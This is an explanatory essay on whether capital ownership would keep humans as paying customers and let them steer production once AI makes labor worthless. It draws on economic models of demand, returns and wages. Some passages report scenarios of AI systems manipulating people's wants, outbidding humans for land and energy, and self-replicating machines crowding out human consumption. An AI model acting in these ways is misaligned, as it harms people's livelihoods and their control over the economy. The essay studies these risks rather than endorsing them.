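# Whether capital ownership keeps humans as paying customers after labor loses value

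## The argument and its assumptions

Most adults in a market economy can buy things because they earn wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots came to do almost all work more cheaply than people, wages could no longer pay for most of what people buy. A common reply is that people would remain customers because they own the shares, buildings and land. They would receive the income from an automated economy and spend it much as they spend wages now. This argument has no settled name, but it appears in economics papers and in online debates about slow AI transitions, and some of the clearest statements of it come from its critics. It depends on several claims about property, firms and law, some of which could fail while others hold.

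### How people come to be customers

A firm's sales revenue all ends up as somebody's income. Workers receive part of it as wages and benefits, and the owners of the things the firm uses receive the rest as profit, interest or rent. Households spend most of what they receive, and their spending becomes revenue for firms. Economists call the fraction of total income that workers receive the labor share, and the fraction that owners receive the capital share. The consumption share is the fraction of an economy's output that households buy, with the rest going to governments, foreigners and firms that are investing.

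*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines how people could lose influence over society without any sudden AI takeover. It puts US consumer spending at around 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and the labor share at around 60 percent. The figures need not match, because households also spend dividends and government payments, and save some of their wages. In an economy with these shares, people mostly make things for other people. In the paper's example, a customer can buy coffee mainly because she can do work that someone else will pay for.

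Newer figures for the labor share are lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This does not show a drop from 60 percent, because the bureau counts only nonfarm business, about 76 percent of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing. But the share has also fallen within the bureau's own series. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a peak of 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and values mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. This decline is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the labor share has been remarkably stable for over a century. They trace that observation to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who published it in 1961, about when the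 bureau's series peaked.

### Capital, claims and full automation

Capital means everything productive besides human labor, including machines, data centers, software, buildings, and land. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, uses the same definition and gives the chair and scissors in a barber shop as examples. The definition excludes the barber's skill, though economists often call skills "human capital". Nobody can collect income from a skill without doing the work or hiring out someone who does, so skills lose their market value along with labor.

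Most people don't own a data center, but they may own a capital claim, which is a legal right to income from capital or to its sale value, such as a share, a bond, a fund unit or a pension entitlement. A pension saver, for example, has a right against a fund, the fund has rights against firms, and only the firms have the machines. The saver can buy groceries with income from a robot's output only if every right in this chain is honored.

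Full automation means that machines can do all economically valuable work more cheaply than people. Lower cost matters as much as ability, because a machine that cuts hair at ten times the barber's price would not put the barber out of business. The definition excludes work that customers value because a human does it, though such work could keep some people earning wages in practice.

The argument assumes full automation rather than predicting it, and the United States was nowhere near full automation by late 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours worked in nonfarm business were 0.2 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and hourly pay after inflation was 1.0 percent higher. Workers were receiving a smaller share of output even though firms still wanted their labor, and most of that decline came before current AI systems existed. Daily Sabah's *US workers'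 share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalization, with automation and "potentially" AI as more recent influences.

### The argument at full strength

If machines produce more than people did, there is more to sell, and every sale is income for someone, so automation does not destroy income. Once wages are a negligible share of that income, nearly all of it goes to owners, who at first are people holding property directly or through funds, companies and governments. These owners will therefore be the ones who buy the products when nobody earns a wage.

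If ordinary property law continued to apply, it would turn humanity into a class of rentiers, people who live on returns from property rather than work. This could happen without charity from AI developers or a revolution in government, and even if people stopped being useful. As long as the machines are themselves property and buy nothing for themselves, every supply chain ends in goods that some human wants and pays for, even if factories sell to one another along the way.

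Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave an early formal version of the argument's central step in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). His model treats machine workers as direct substitutes for human ones. Once the machines are cheap enough to build, wages fall as fast as computer prices. With numbers he considers conservative, both halve every two years while world output doubles every 18 months. Wages might well end up below what a human needs to survive, but human consumption can still rise rapidly, he writes, "if humans own a fixed fraction of capital". The model shows what follows from that condition but does not explain why humans would keep a fixed fraction.

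Hanson was less guarded in a popular article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that owners of real estate and of machine-related businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and that any small part of that wealth should let humans live comfortably, "even if not as all-powerful gods". He did not work out in the article which humans would hold that part.

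After a conversation with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan restated their shared view in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*. Wages fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans live well above subsistence because they also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. He calls this "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning that people enjoy the rising plenty the economist Julian Simon expected, while the robot population grows until each robot earns only its keep. Caplan put the point more strongly in Econlib (2016), in comments on *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy run by computer copies of human brains. He paraphrases the book as predicting that robots will "dominate" people no more than rank-and-file workers "dominate" shareholders. This comparison holds only while robots own no shares. Human workers can buy stock, and robots that could do the same would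 gradually become shareholders themselves.

Other writers assume human ownership without arguing for it. Trammell and Patel expect that, without strong redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are wealthiest when the transition comes, or to their heirs. They worry about inequality among humans and take it for granted that the owners will be human. They describe even the entrepreneurs of the future as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Kulveit and colleagues are more cautious, and list capital ownership as one of several ways people might still benefit from growth as the labor share goes to zero, along with government redistribution and basic income schemes.

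### Five premises

For the whole argument to go through, five things have to be true:

1. Returns on capital can replace wages.
2. Ownership is wide enough for people in general to receive those returns.
3. Human holdings keep up as new capital comes into being.
4. Firms act for their owners.
5. Courts, governments and financial institutions honor capital claims.

Trammell and Patel report that capital's share of income in developed countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent, and they expect it to rise to 100 percent once labor no longer limits production. If capital owners receive all income and total income has not shrunk, their returns in total more than cover what wages used to cover. Whether a particular household's returns cover what its wages did depends on what it owns and what its purchases cost.

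Broad ownership is a harder assumption to meet, because nearly everyone grows up able to do some work, but nobody is born owning shares unless a parent or a state provides them. A wage economy spreads purchasing power (the quantity of goods and services a person's income and wealth can buy) widely, though unequally, because it needs workers, whereas an economy of owners has no similar need that would spread it.

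Hanson's argument assumes that existing owners keep a fixed fraction of all capital, but new firms could dilute that fraction. If every human held an equal stake in every firm in the world on the day automation was complete, a firm founded the next day would still belong to its founders and backers, and the old stakes would not entitle anyone to part of it. If much of the growth happens in such new firms, existing owners' holdings can rise in value while their fraction of all capital falls.

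A share gives its holder a claim on a firm's profits and usually a vote, but not control of daily decisions. Shareholders already rely on managers whose interests differ from theirs. In an AI-run firm, where humans are the owners and AI systems make the decisions, those managers may also work faster than the owners can follow. The argument depends on such firms continuing to pay out profits and take direction from people who could not run them.

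The last premise concerns force and law. Hanson argued for it in *Prefer Law to Values*, an October 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, by comparing life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so whether the locals respect property matters much more than whether they value those skills. Hanson thinks that if the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable if not central place in their world. An expatriate whose pension is stolen can appeal to courts and perhaps to a government at home, both made up of people who may need a pension themselves one day. For the comparison to hold, Hanson has to assume that robots would have comparable reasons to protect human property.

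### Two conclusions

People who make the argument may be defending either of two conclusions. The weaker one is that people can still buy what they need. The stronger one is that their spending, as buyers and investors, still determines what the economy produces. Today the two tend to be true together, since the households that earn most of the income also do most of the buying.

Hanson's 2001 paper contains an expression that helps to separate them. In slightly simplified notation, a person's consumption is

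εY + wl

where Y is total output, ε is the fraction of it that the person receives through ownership, w is the wage and l is the part of her time that she spends working. Full automation shrinks the second term to almost nothing and leaves εY. The weak conclusion depends on the size of that product, for each person, at the prices she faces. The strong conclusion depends on ε alone, added up over all humans, because that sum is the human part of all spending power.

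Suppose total output starts at 100, all of it going to humans, and grows to 10,000 while the human share falls to 5 percent. Human income is then 500, five times what it was. If the prices of food, housing and energy have not risen to match, people are much richer than before but have only 5 percent of total spending power. The weak conclusion then holds, but the strong one does not. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, and reserve the term absolute disempowerment for cases where people struggle to meet even basic needs.

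Humans could also steer production while most people had nothing to spend. If a few thousand families owned everything, humans would still hold 100 percent of spending power, and production would follow human wishes in every detail. The label "strong" therefore needs some care, because human steering in total does not guarantee that any particular person can buy dinner. For both conclusions to hold for people in general, humans must keep their total share of spending power and ownership must remain broad.

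Each conclusion therefore depends on different premises. For everyone to live comfortably, ownership must be broad and claims must be honored, but human holdings can be heavily diluted if growth is fast enough, and managers can ignore shareholders on everything except the dividend. For humans to steer production, their holdings must keep pace with the whole economy, and firms must respond to what their owners want. Hanson's retirees live comfortably but don't steer production, so they illustrate only the weak conclusion. Caplan's comparison with shareholders implies something closer to the strong conclusion, but the retirees' comfort is no evidence for it.

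## Staying a customer and steering production

The comfort of Hanson's retirees depends on their purchasing power. If a year of ordinary living costs $20,000 and a retiree receives $60,000 from her shares, she can pay for three such years. Other people's wealth doesn't affect how much she can buy unless their spending changes the prices she pays.

Buyers and investors steer production when what they pay for influences what an economy makes. One way to measure this influence is to suppose that everyone began to want quite different things from what they now buy, and to estimate what share of the world's factories would have to retool. If one factory in a hundred would, people are steering about a hundredth of production, however much each of them can afford. People can also have purchasing power where producers ignore sales. A state bakery that bakes to a fixed plan sells bread to anyone with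 money, but its sales don't change the plan.

People now steer production through their work as well as their spending. Kulveit and colleagues list boycotts, strikes, ethical shopping, donations and the choice of one employer over another, though they think the ordinary preferences that guide what people buy and how they work matter more than deliberate campaigns. Full automation would remove the influence that comes through work. A chemist can refuse to work for a tobacco company today, but the refusal would no longer hurt the company once a machine does chemistry more cheaply. Someone who lives on dividends therefore has fewer ways to steer production than a wage earner with the same income.

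### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, would be hard to detect in the usual statistics, because GDP and household incomes could both be rising. In the extreme case Kulveit and colleagues describe, almost all economic activity would go into AI operations, such as vast computing facilities running calculations that no human understands and that serve no human goal. They regard this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own goals.

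A small share of a rich world is tolerable if it stays safe. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi writes that he would happily take freedom from aging and a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies, provided the political order was stable enough for him to enjoy the money in peace. He is discussing inequality among humans, but the condition matters at least as much where the larger owners are machines.

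Absolute disempowerment is the case where owning capital does not keep humans as paying customers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, and that firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for humans because serving AI systems is more profitable. Food and housing would become expensive and then partly unavailable, while entertainment would stay cheap because it needs mostly computation.

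A small share of spending is not enough to make firms stop serving humans. Firms routinely serve small groups of customers who cover the cost. If humans spend 500 in an economy of 10,000, they are a larger market than when they spent 100 in an economy of 100. Suppliers have a reason to leave only if human spending falls in absolute terms or inputs become more expensive, which the competition for land and energy could cause.

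*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots with legal rights join the workforce, become the world's main producers and consumers, and pay small dividends to their creators. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same land, farming stops in one region after another, and most people starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to prevent, not a forecast. The scenario illustrates how little protection people have when they have lost their wages and own nothing. It is not a case of human owners going hungry, because only a tiny fraction of people still own robots by then.

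### Who will buy the output?

Many people doubt that an economy could get this far. They argue that if workers have no wages, firms have no customers, and production must shrink until someone pays people again. This would be reassuring if true, because the machine economy could not continue without human buyers. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, from Senator Sanders's office, is a recent popular version of this argument. It complains that no leader of the AI industry has tried to explain where demand will come from when most people cannot afford the products.

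In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas tests the claim with a parable. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners of nets and ladders, and everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

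A numerical version shows what drives the result. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. With labor taking 60 percent of income, the economy as a whole spends 62 cents of each extra dollar. There is also some consumption that does not depend on income, 38 units of it, and total output is this baseline divided by the fraction of income that people do not spend:

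38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

Now AI cuts labor's share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The economy now spends 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, so output is 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52. That is a drop of nearly half, even though the machines could make far more than before. Output falls mostly because the owners spend so little of their extra income. If they spent about 58 cents of each extra dollar, output would stay at 100, though the workers would be just as poor.

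Imas sets investment to zero to isolate the effect, so the money that owners do not spend disappears in this calculation. Economists have argued for two centuries about what happens to that money. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff draws on Jean-Baptiste Say, the French economist whose 1803 treatise is the usual source for the idea that production generates the income needed to buy what it produces. But people who receive that income may save it. The collapse claim depends on whether owners who save lend the money to someone who spends it or spend it on new equipment themselves.

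### Demand without households

A dollar spent on a data center is revenue for the firms that build it, just as a dollar spent on dinner is revenue for a restaurant. Some purchases between firms are not an independent source of demand. A baker, for example, buys less flour when bread stops selling. But the baker buys an oven for what it will earn over years, and national accounts count it as investment, a final use of output alongside consumption.

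Suppose a mining company buys robots to dig more ore, and a robot maker buys the ore to build more robots. Each company's expansion creates sales for the other, and both can grow as long as their owners reinvest the profits. No household needs to buy robots or ore. The owners still need a reason to postpone consumption, such as a plan to consume later or the pleasure of owning a growing company. A rule that automatically reinvests every dividend would also keep the profits invested.

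Imas extends the model to include investment. Before automation, investment is 15 percent of output. Once wages have collapsed, it would have to be more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, and without them output falls to about 37. Interest rates would normally fall until people borrowed all the savings, but they may not fall far enough, since savers can hold cash instead of lending at a loss.

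Under full automation, however, profitable projects could well appear. If machines can do every job, they can build more machines, and a shortage of workers no longer limits expansion. If new capital earns 20 percent a year, there is no reason for interest rates to approach zero. The collapse story therefore holds only if AI can replace nearly everyone but leaves little worth investing in. This could happen if land or energy ran short, or if every firm expected weak sales and cut investment, which would itself weaken sales.

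Imas ends up doubting that AI will shrink the economy, partly because people keep finding new things to want and partly because governments would probably act first. Imas thinks slower growth is more likely than negative growth.

An economy of owners can also fail by saving too little. In "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas works through, young workers save for retirement and their savings pay for the capital stock. Longer-lasting software first raises programmers' wages, then drives them down because firms can reuse old code. The young then save less, while the retired, who own the capital, spend it. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8 percent but later settles 4.2 percent below where it began, with the capital stock down 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people in the same model end up permanently better off. Both models produce decline only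 under an extreme combination of circumstances, and neither supports the general claim that production must stop when people no longer earn wages.

### The demand problem during a transition

The claim is stronger while automation is still spreading. A plant built to make family cars cannot switch to making cooling equipment for data centers in a month, so if income moves quickly from workers to owners, firms can be left equipped to make products for customers who no longer buy them.

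Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition can make this worse. In their illustrative example, a task costs a firm $100 when a worker does it and $30 when an AI system does. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her lost pay from other sources, so she is $70 poorer, and she would have spent half of that $70 at firms in this sector. Automating the task therefore saves the firm $70 and costs the sector $35 in sales. If the sector has 100 equal firms, the firm that automates loses only 35 cents of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

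In the model, each further task is harder to hand over to AI. A single owner of all hundred firms would stop when integrating one more task cost $35. Competing firms continue until it costs almost $70, about twice as far. They do this even if they all foresee the result, and their owners end up losing along with the workers.

Spending by the owners narrows the gap. With these numbers, it would replace all the lost demand if owners spent at least half of their profits in the same sector. If the AI system cost $70 per task instead of $30, the saving would be only $30, and owners could not make up the $35 of lost sales even if they spent all their profit there. So the argument that owners' spending will replace the lost demand is weakest when AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

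Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the limit of this process as "boundless productivity and zero demand", but their equations don't go that far. In their model, a sector that replaces every worker still has demand from outside the sector and from whatever the displaced workers can still spend. The model also covers only one sector in one period, so it cannot show an economy rebuilding itself around new buyers. They add that the sign of this process, falling profits together with mass layoffs, would appear only if displacement were larger than any seen so far.

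*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) suggests that consumer demand could weaken early, because high-income households account for a disproportionate share of consumption and include many of the white-collar workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI in the near term. The paper uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but provides wages to fewer people. GDP would then be a poor guide to how many customers a shop can expect.

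### Who steers what owners reinvest

If investment does replace household demand, the longer-run question is how that affects households' ability to steer production. Suppose humans own all the capital in a fully automated economy, and it is worth 100. It returns 20 percent a year after replacing worn-out equipment, so net output is 20. The owners spend 4 percent of their wealth, which is 4, and reinvest the other 16, so consumption is one fifth of net output. The next year capital is worth 116 and the owners spend 4.64. Their consumption grows by 16 percent a year and doubles in less than five years.

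These people are still customers, but their purchases for their own use account for only a fifth of what the economy makes. Consumption's share of net output is the fraction of wealth that owners spend divided by the rate of return. If owners still spent 4 percent of their wealth, consumption would be four fifths of output at a 5 percent return and one tenth at a 40 percent return. Better machines make owners richer faster but, unless owners spend a larger fraction of their wealth, reduce the share of production that they currently consume, even though no AI system owns anything.

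Do humans steer the four fifths? There is a good case that they do. The reinvested part is theirs, and they put it back only because they would rather have more later. A machine that builds other machines is then a roundabout way of making dinners. The arithmetic bears this out. At a discount rate of 20 percent, a stream of consumption that starts at 4 and grows by 16 percent a year is worth

4 / (0.20 − 0.16) = 100

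today, which is the value of all the capital. On this view nothing in the economy has any value except what its human owners will eventually take out of it.

About half of that 100, though, is consumption more than twenty years away, when the economy would be about nineteen times larger. The argument depends on the owners' claims remaining valid that long, and on the owners eventually spending some of what they earn. If they always reinvested all their returns, their wealth would grow by 20 percent a year and humans would own everything, but production would serve only its own expansion.

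The case against human steering concerns what the 16 buys. An owner who tells a fund to earn the highest return makes only that decision, and the fund chooses among chip plants, mines and power stations by comparing profits. With four fifths of output going to investment, those profits depend largely on what other expanding firms want to buy. If people's tastes changed completely, makers of consumer goods would have to retool, but firms that build machines for other machine builders might hardly be affected.

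Owners could still change the proportions. If they spent 8 percent of their wealth instead of 4, consumption would rise to two fifths of output and growth would slow to 12 percent. The shift would take time because capital such as chip plants can't be turned directly into consumer goods, and prices of consumer goods would rise until factories had adjusted. So humans in this example control how much the economy reinvests, with a delay, but have much less influence over what that investment consists of.

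Human owners would have more influence over production if they cared about what they invested in. Thezvi objects to the distinction between consumption and investment because many forms of investment are "de facto consumption". A billionaire who funds a rocket company because he wants to see people on Mars is steering production as directly as someone who orders a meal, although the accounts record an investment. On this view, counting only the fifth spent on consumption would understate human influence. A pension fund with a duty to earn the best return does not invest this way, so the correction matters less as more capital passes through such funds.

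Unlike mere recipients, these owners have the right to change their minds. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most value and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. They treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, in which society decides how much of a growing stock to take now and how much to leave. In a simple version, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which humans discount the future, which they put at around 4 percent. People would receive 4 from a stock of 100, the same as the owners in the example. But the AI systems would decide how to use the other 16, and humans would depend on being able to collect the tax.

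### AI systems as consumers

Economists normally treat a firm's spending as a means to consumption, because its profits go to people who then consume. This holds when an AI system buys computing time to fill its owner's orders. But if the system controlled its own money and bought the same computing time for a project it had chosen, the purchase would be consumption in the ordinary economic sense, because it would serve no further customer. Some supply chains would then end with an AI buyer instead of a human one. Kulveit and colleagues write of AI consumption alongside AI labor, and mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. How they could legally own property is a separate question.

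A government that taxed human consumption but treated AI spending as business investment would collect the tax only from humans. Korinek and Lockwood expect a consumption tax to become inadequate for this reason once AI systems absorb enough resources.

It is less clear that AI systems would want anything for themselves. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents that needed energy to keep running produced goods, traded and negotiated over access to opportunities without being told to behave economically. The experimenters built in the need for energy, so the results show how agents act when they have something to lose, not that they acquire such needs unprompted. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey tests in which language models choose much as textbook consumers do, as well as work disputing that the models' preferences are stable. They think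 there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

AI demand might not require AIs to want anything. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from sound ones. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. A market can therefore stop serving people without any machine intending it. The model's result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, so reliable inspection would remove its main cause.

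Defenders of the ownership argument can accept that AI systems consume and still hold the weaker conclusion, that humans remain paying customers, as long as AI and human buyers do not compete too hard for the same resources. They cannot defend the stronger conclusion, that humans steer production, in the same way, because humans do not direct the money that AI systems spend for their own purposes.

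### Whose wants the money expresses

Even if humans did all the spending, it might not reflect wants they formed themselves. A mild version of this problem arises when an AI system shops on someone's behalf. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can specify their preferences completely, so the system will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If these errors are random and independent, and no single buyer is large enough to move prices, the errors roughly cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But prices stop doing so if millions of people use systems with the same bias toward one marketplace, or if a seller can manipulate those systems.

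A buyer can notice that she has received the wrong shoes, but she has no such signal if an AI system has changed which shoes she wants. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that could reliably override human judgment and values after learning from vast numbers of trials what moves people. A seller with that ability may find it cheaper to change the customer than the product. People would still get what they asked for, and human spending could be 100 percent of the total, but whoever shaped their wants would be steering production. The same applies to investment. According to Thezvi, one unstated assumption of the optimistic view is that people will keep making sensible investment decisions when AI systems far outmatch their minds.

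One reply is that other people have always shaped what a person wants. People learn to like coffee from one another, and advertisers have long tried to influence what people buy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture produces much of what people value, but they think it still makes sense to ask whether a given influence is good for the people it affects. The degree of control matters too. Advertisers today compete with one another and with friends and parents, and most of them fail with most people. A similar balance of influences might survive if many AI systems with different owners promoted different things, or if each person had an adviser that worked only for her. It would be much harder to keep if a few systems did most of both the persuading and the advising.

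Manipulation can threaten people's ability to buy necessities as well as their influence over what gets produced. A hungry person is hard to talk out of wanting food, but someone who can be persuaded to want almost anything can be persuaded to sell her shares. Imas, who favors giving everyone a stake in the capital stock, would forbid people to sell their stakes, because some would lose them through bad choices, urgent needs or scams and be left with neither wages nor capital income.

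## Whether returns on capital can replace wages

Someone who keeps her shares still needs them to pay enough to live on. In the past, each additional machine tended to earn less than the one before, because there were only so many workers to use it. The ownership argument works only if this decline in earnings stops once machines no longer depend on workers.

### Complements and substitutes

How fast returns fall depends on how easily firms can use capital in place of labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 2 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labor are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

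A standard production function shows why the number 1 matters:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If owners and workers each receive what the last unit of their input adds to output, capital's share of income is

aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which owners receive 30 and workers 70. Its capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. The result depends on the elasticity (figures rounded):

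| Elasticity | Output | Owners' income | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 137 | 6 | 131 | 4% |
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 2 | 272 | 156 | 115 | 58% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners with ten times as much capital earn a fifth of their former income. Trammell and Patel compare these owners to owners of desert oases who keep digging until the desert is a swamp and nobody will pay much for water. At an elasticity of 2, owners' income rises fivefold, and their share of total income would approach 100 percent if capital kept growing.

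Wages rise in all three cases, so a labor share falling toward zero does not by itself make workers poorer. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) applies a function of this kind to AI labor and finds that when the elasticity is above 1, human wages fall relative to what AI labor earns. This is a weaker result than a fall in human wages themselves. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, claims that wages go to zero, but uses a function with an elasticity of exactly 1, in which wages rise as the number of workers shrinks.

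When machines can replace labor completely, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is infinite. Suppose each robot does exactly one person's work. A hundred people working beside 900 robots do a tenth of the work and receive a tenth of the income from it. Beside 99,900 robots, they receive 0.1 percent. Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent because factories can keep adding robots much faster than the population grows.

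### Why capital has not taken over already

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that capital has long been a good substitute for labor. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labor, at least in the United States. They also note that among technologically advanced countries, capital's share of income tends to be smaller where there is more capital per worker. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution to the scarcity of labor, which pushed up wages as machines became plentiful.

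Another sign is what inventors work on. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Most innovation has instead gone into saving labor, which suggests that firms were short of labor.

Piketty's main evidence for the opposing view is that Britain and France had less capital in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income was lower then too. Trammell and Patel offer several other explanations for this, including unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time.

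All of this evidence comes from machines that needed people to run them. It shows how large a change full automation would be, but not whether it will happen. Trammell and Patel expect full automation mainly because it would be so valuable. They think that if some important goods or services still needed people, the share of budgets spent on AI would eventually level off or shrink, and the labor share could even rise.

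### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. He sees two ways it could. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, or capital could grow without limit until its income dwarfs what people still earn. He concentrates on the second possibility.

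For capital to grow forever, each new machine must earn more than a hurdle rate. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for postponing consumption, and they also need to recover the machine's loss in value. Fast progress makes this loss larger, because a working chip becomes nearly worthless when a much better one appears. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the hurdle rate is 33 percent. If the return falls below that, for example because land runs short, accumulation stops. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70 or 80 percent.

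The example probably overstates the hurdle. Progress that makes last year's chip obsolete also lets each dollar of new savings buy more computing. Albrecht lists cheaper investment among the forces that lower the hurdle, but the 33 percent figure does not include it.

If capital's share of output stopped at 80 percent, people without capital would be much better off than if it reached 100 percent, since a fifth of a far larger output would still go to wages. But Albrecht's objection applies to an economy where people and machines still do somewhat different things. If machines can do every job more cheaply, the economy is closer to the perfect substitution that he mostly sets aside, and capital's share can approach 100 percent even if his condition doesn't hold forever.

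### Wages when machines can do everything

Even then, wages would not have to be zero. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing can do any job at some cost. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, is supplementary. Computing eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it too. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

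The cost of the computing that could replace a worker caps her wage. If $3,000 of computing can do a year of an accountant's work, no employer will pay her $4,000 for it. Wages stop rising with output, and labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing capacity grows.

By Restrepo's estimates, this could take a lot of computing. He equates each person's work with between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, based on estimates for the human brain, and puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21. For 8 billion people, even the low estimate comes to 8,000 times current capacity. Labor's share of income cannot exceed people's share of combined human and machine capacity, and that limit would fall to one half only once computing had grown 8,000-fold. If AI systems need less computing than a brain to do the same job, the limit would reach one half sooner, and a person's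 time would be worth less.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AI. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much collectively. This holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A farmer in the AI-free zone would also need land, and might have to outbid a data center developer for it. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects it to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

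*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds ordinary capital, such as buildings, to a model in which AI capital substitutes perfectly for labor. As AI capital grows, wages and the rent on each unit of AI capital both fall, because humans and AI compete for the same work. Suppose ordinary capital receives 30 percent of income. If total human and AI work rose tenfold while the number of buildings stayed the same, wages and rents on AI capital would halve, while each building would earn five times as much. A household's income would then depend heavily on which kind of capital it owned, at least until investors built more buildings. If the number of buildings also rose tenfold, wages and rents would return to their original levels.

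### What sets the rate of return

When returns diminish, people add capital until the return drops to the minimum that savers will accept. In a fully automated economy, the return doesn't have to fall. If machines make all the machines and buildings, ten times as much capital produces ten times as much output, and technology determines the return. For example, if equipment worth 100 produces 50 a year, and 30 of that goes to replacing worn-out and outdated equipment, the return is 20 percent. Savers' patience then determines how much of the 20 they reinvest, and so how fast the economy grows. Shortages of land or energy would bring diminishing returns back.

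*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the source of profit disappears once machines have replaced all workers. This follows directly from its model's assumption that only workers create surplus value, the Marxian term for what they produce beyond their own pay. In ordinary accounting, an owner whose robots make goods that sell for more than they cost still has a profit to spend.

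A high return on new capital can make existing shares cheaper. If a company's dividend grows at a steady rate, its share is worth

dividend / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a share pays $5 a year, the dividend grows by 2 percent a year, and investors require a 7 percent return. The share is worth $100. After automation it pays $8, growing by 5 percent a year, but investors now require 20 percent because they can earn that elsewhere. The share is now worth about $53, so its owner receives 60 percent more income but could sell it for only about half as much. If the dividend instead grew as fast as an economy growing by 16 percent a year, the share would be worth $200. The price therefore depends on how much of the growth existing companies capture.

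Trammell and Patel acknowledge that share prices may fall but say that dividends are the relevant comparison. That is right for someone who lives on dividends, but share prices matter to someone who has to sell shares to pay a hospital bill. Owners of old bonds would do even worse than shareholders because their income is fixed. A thirty-year bond that paid $3 a year and returned $100 at the end would be worth about $15 if interest rates rose to 20 percent.

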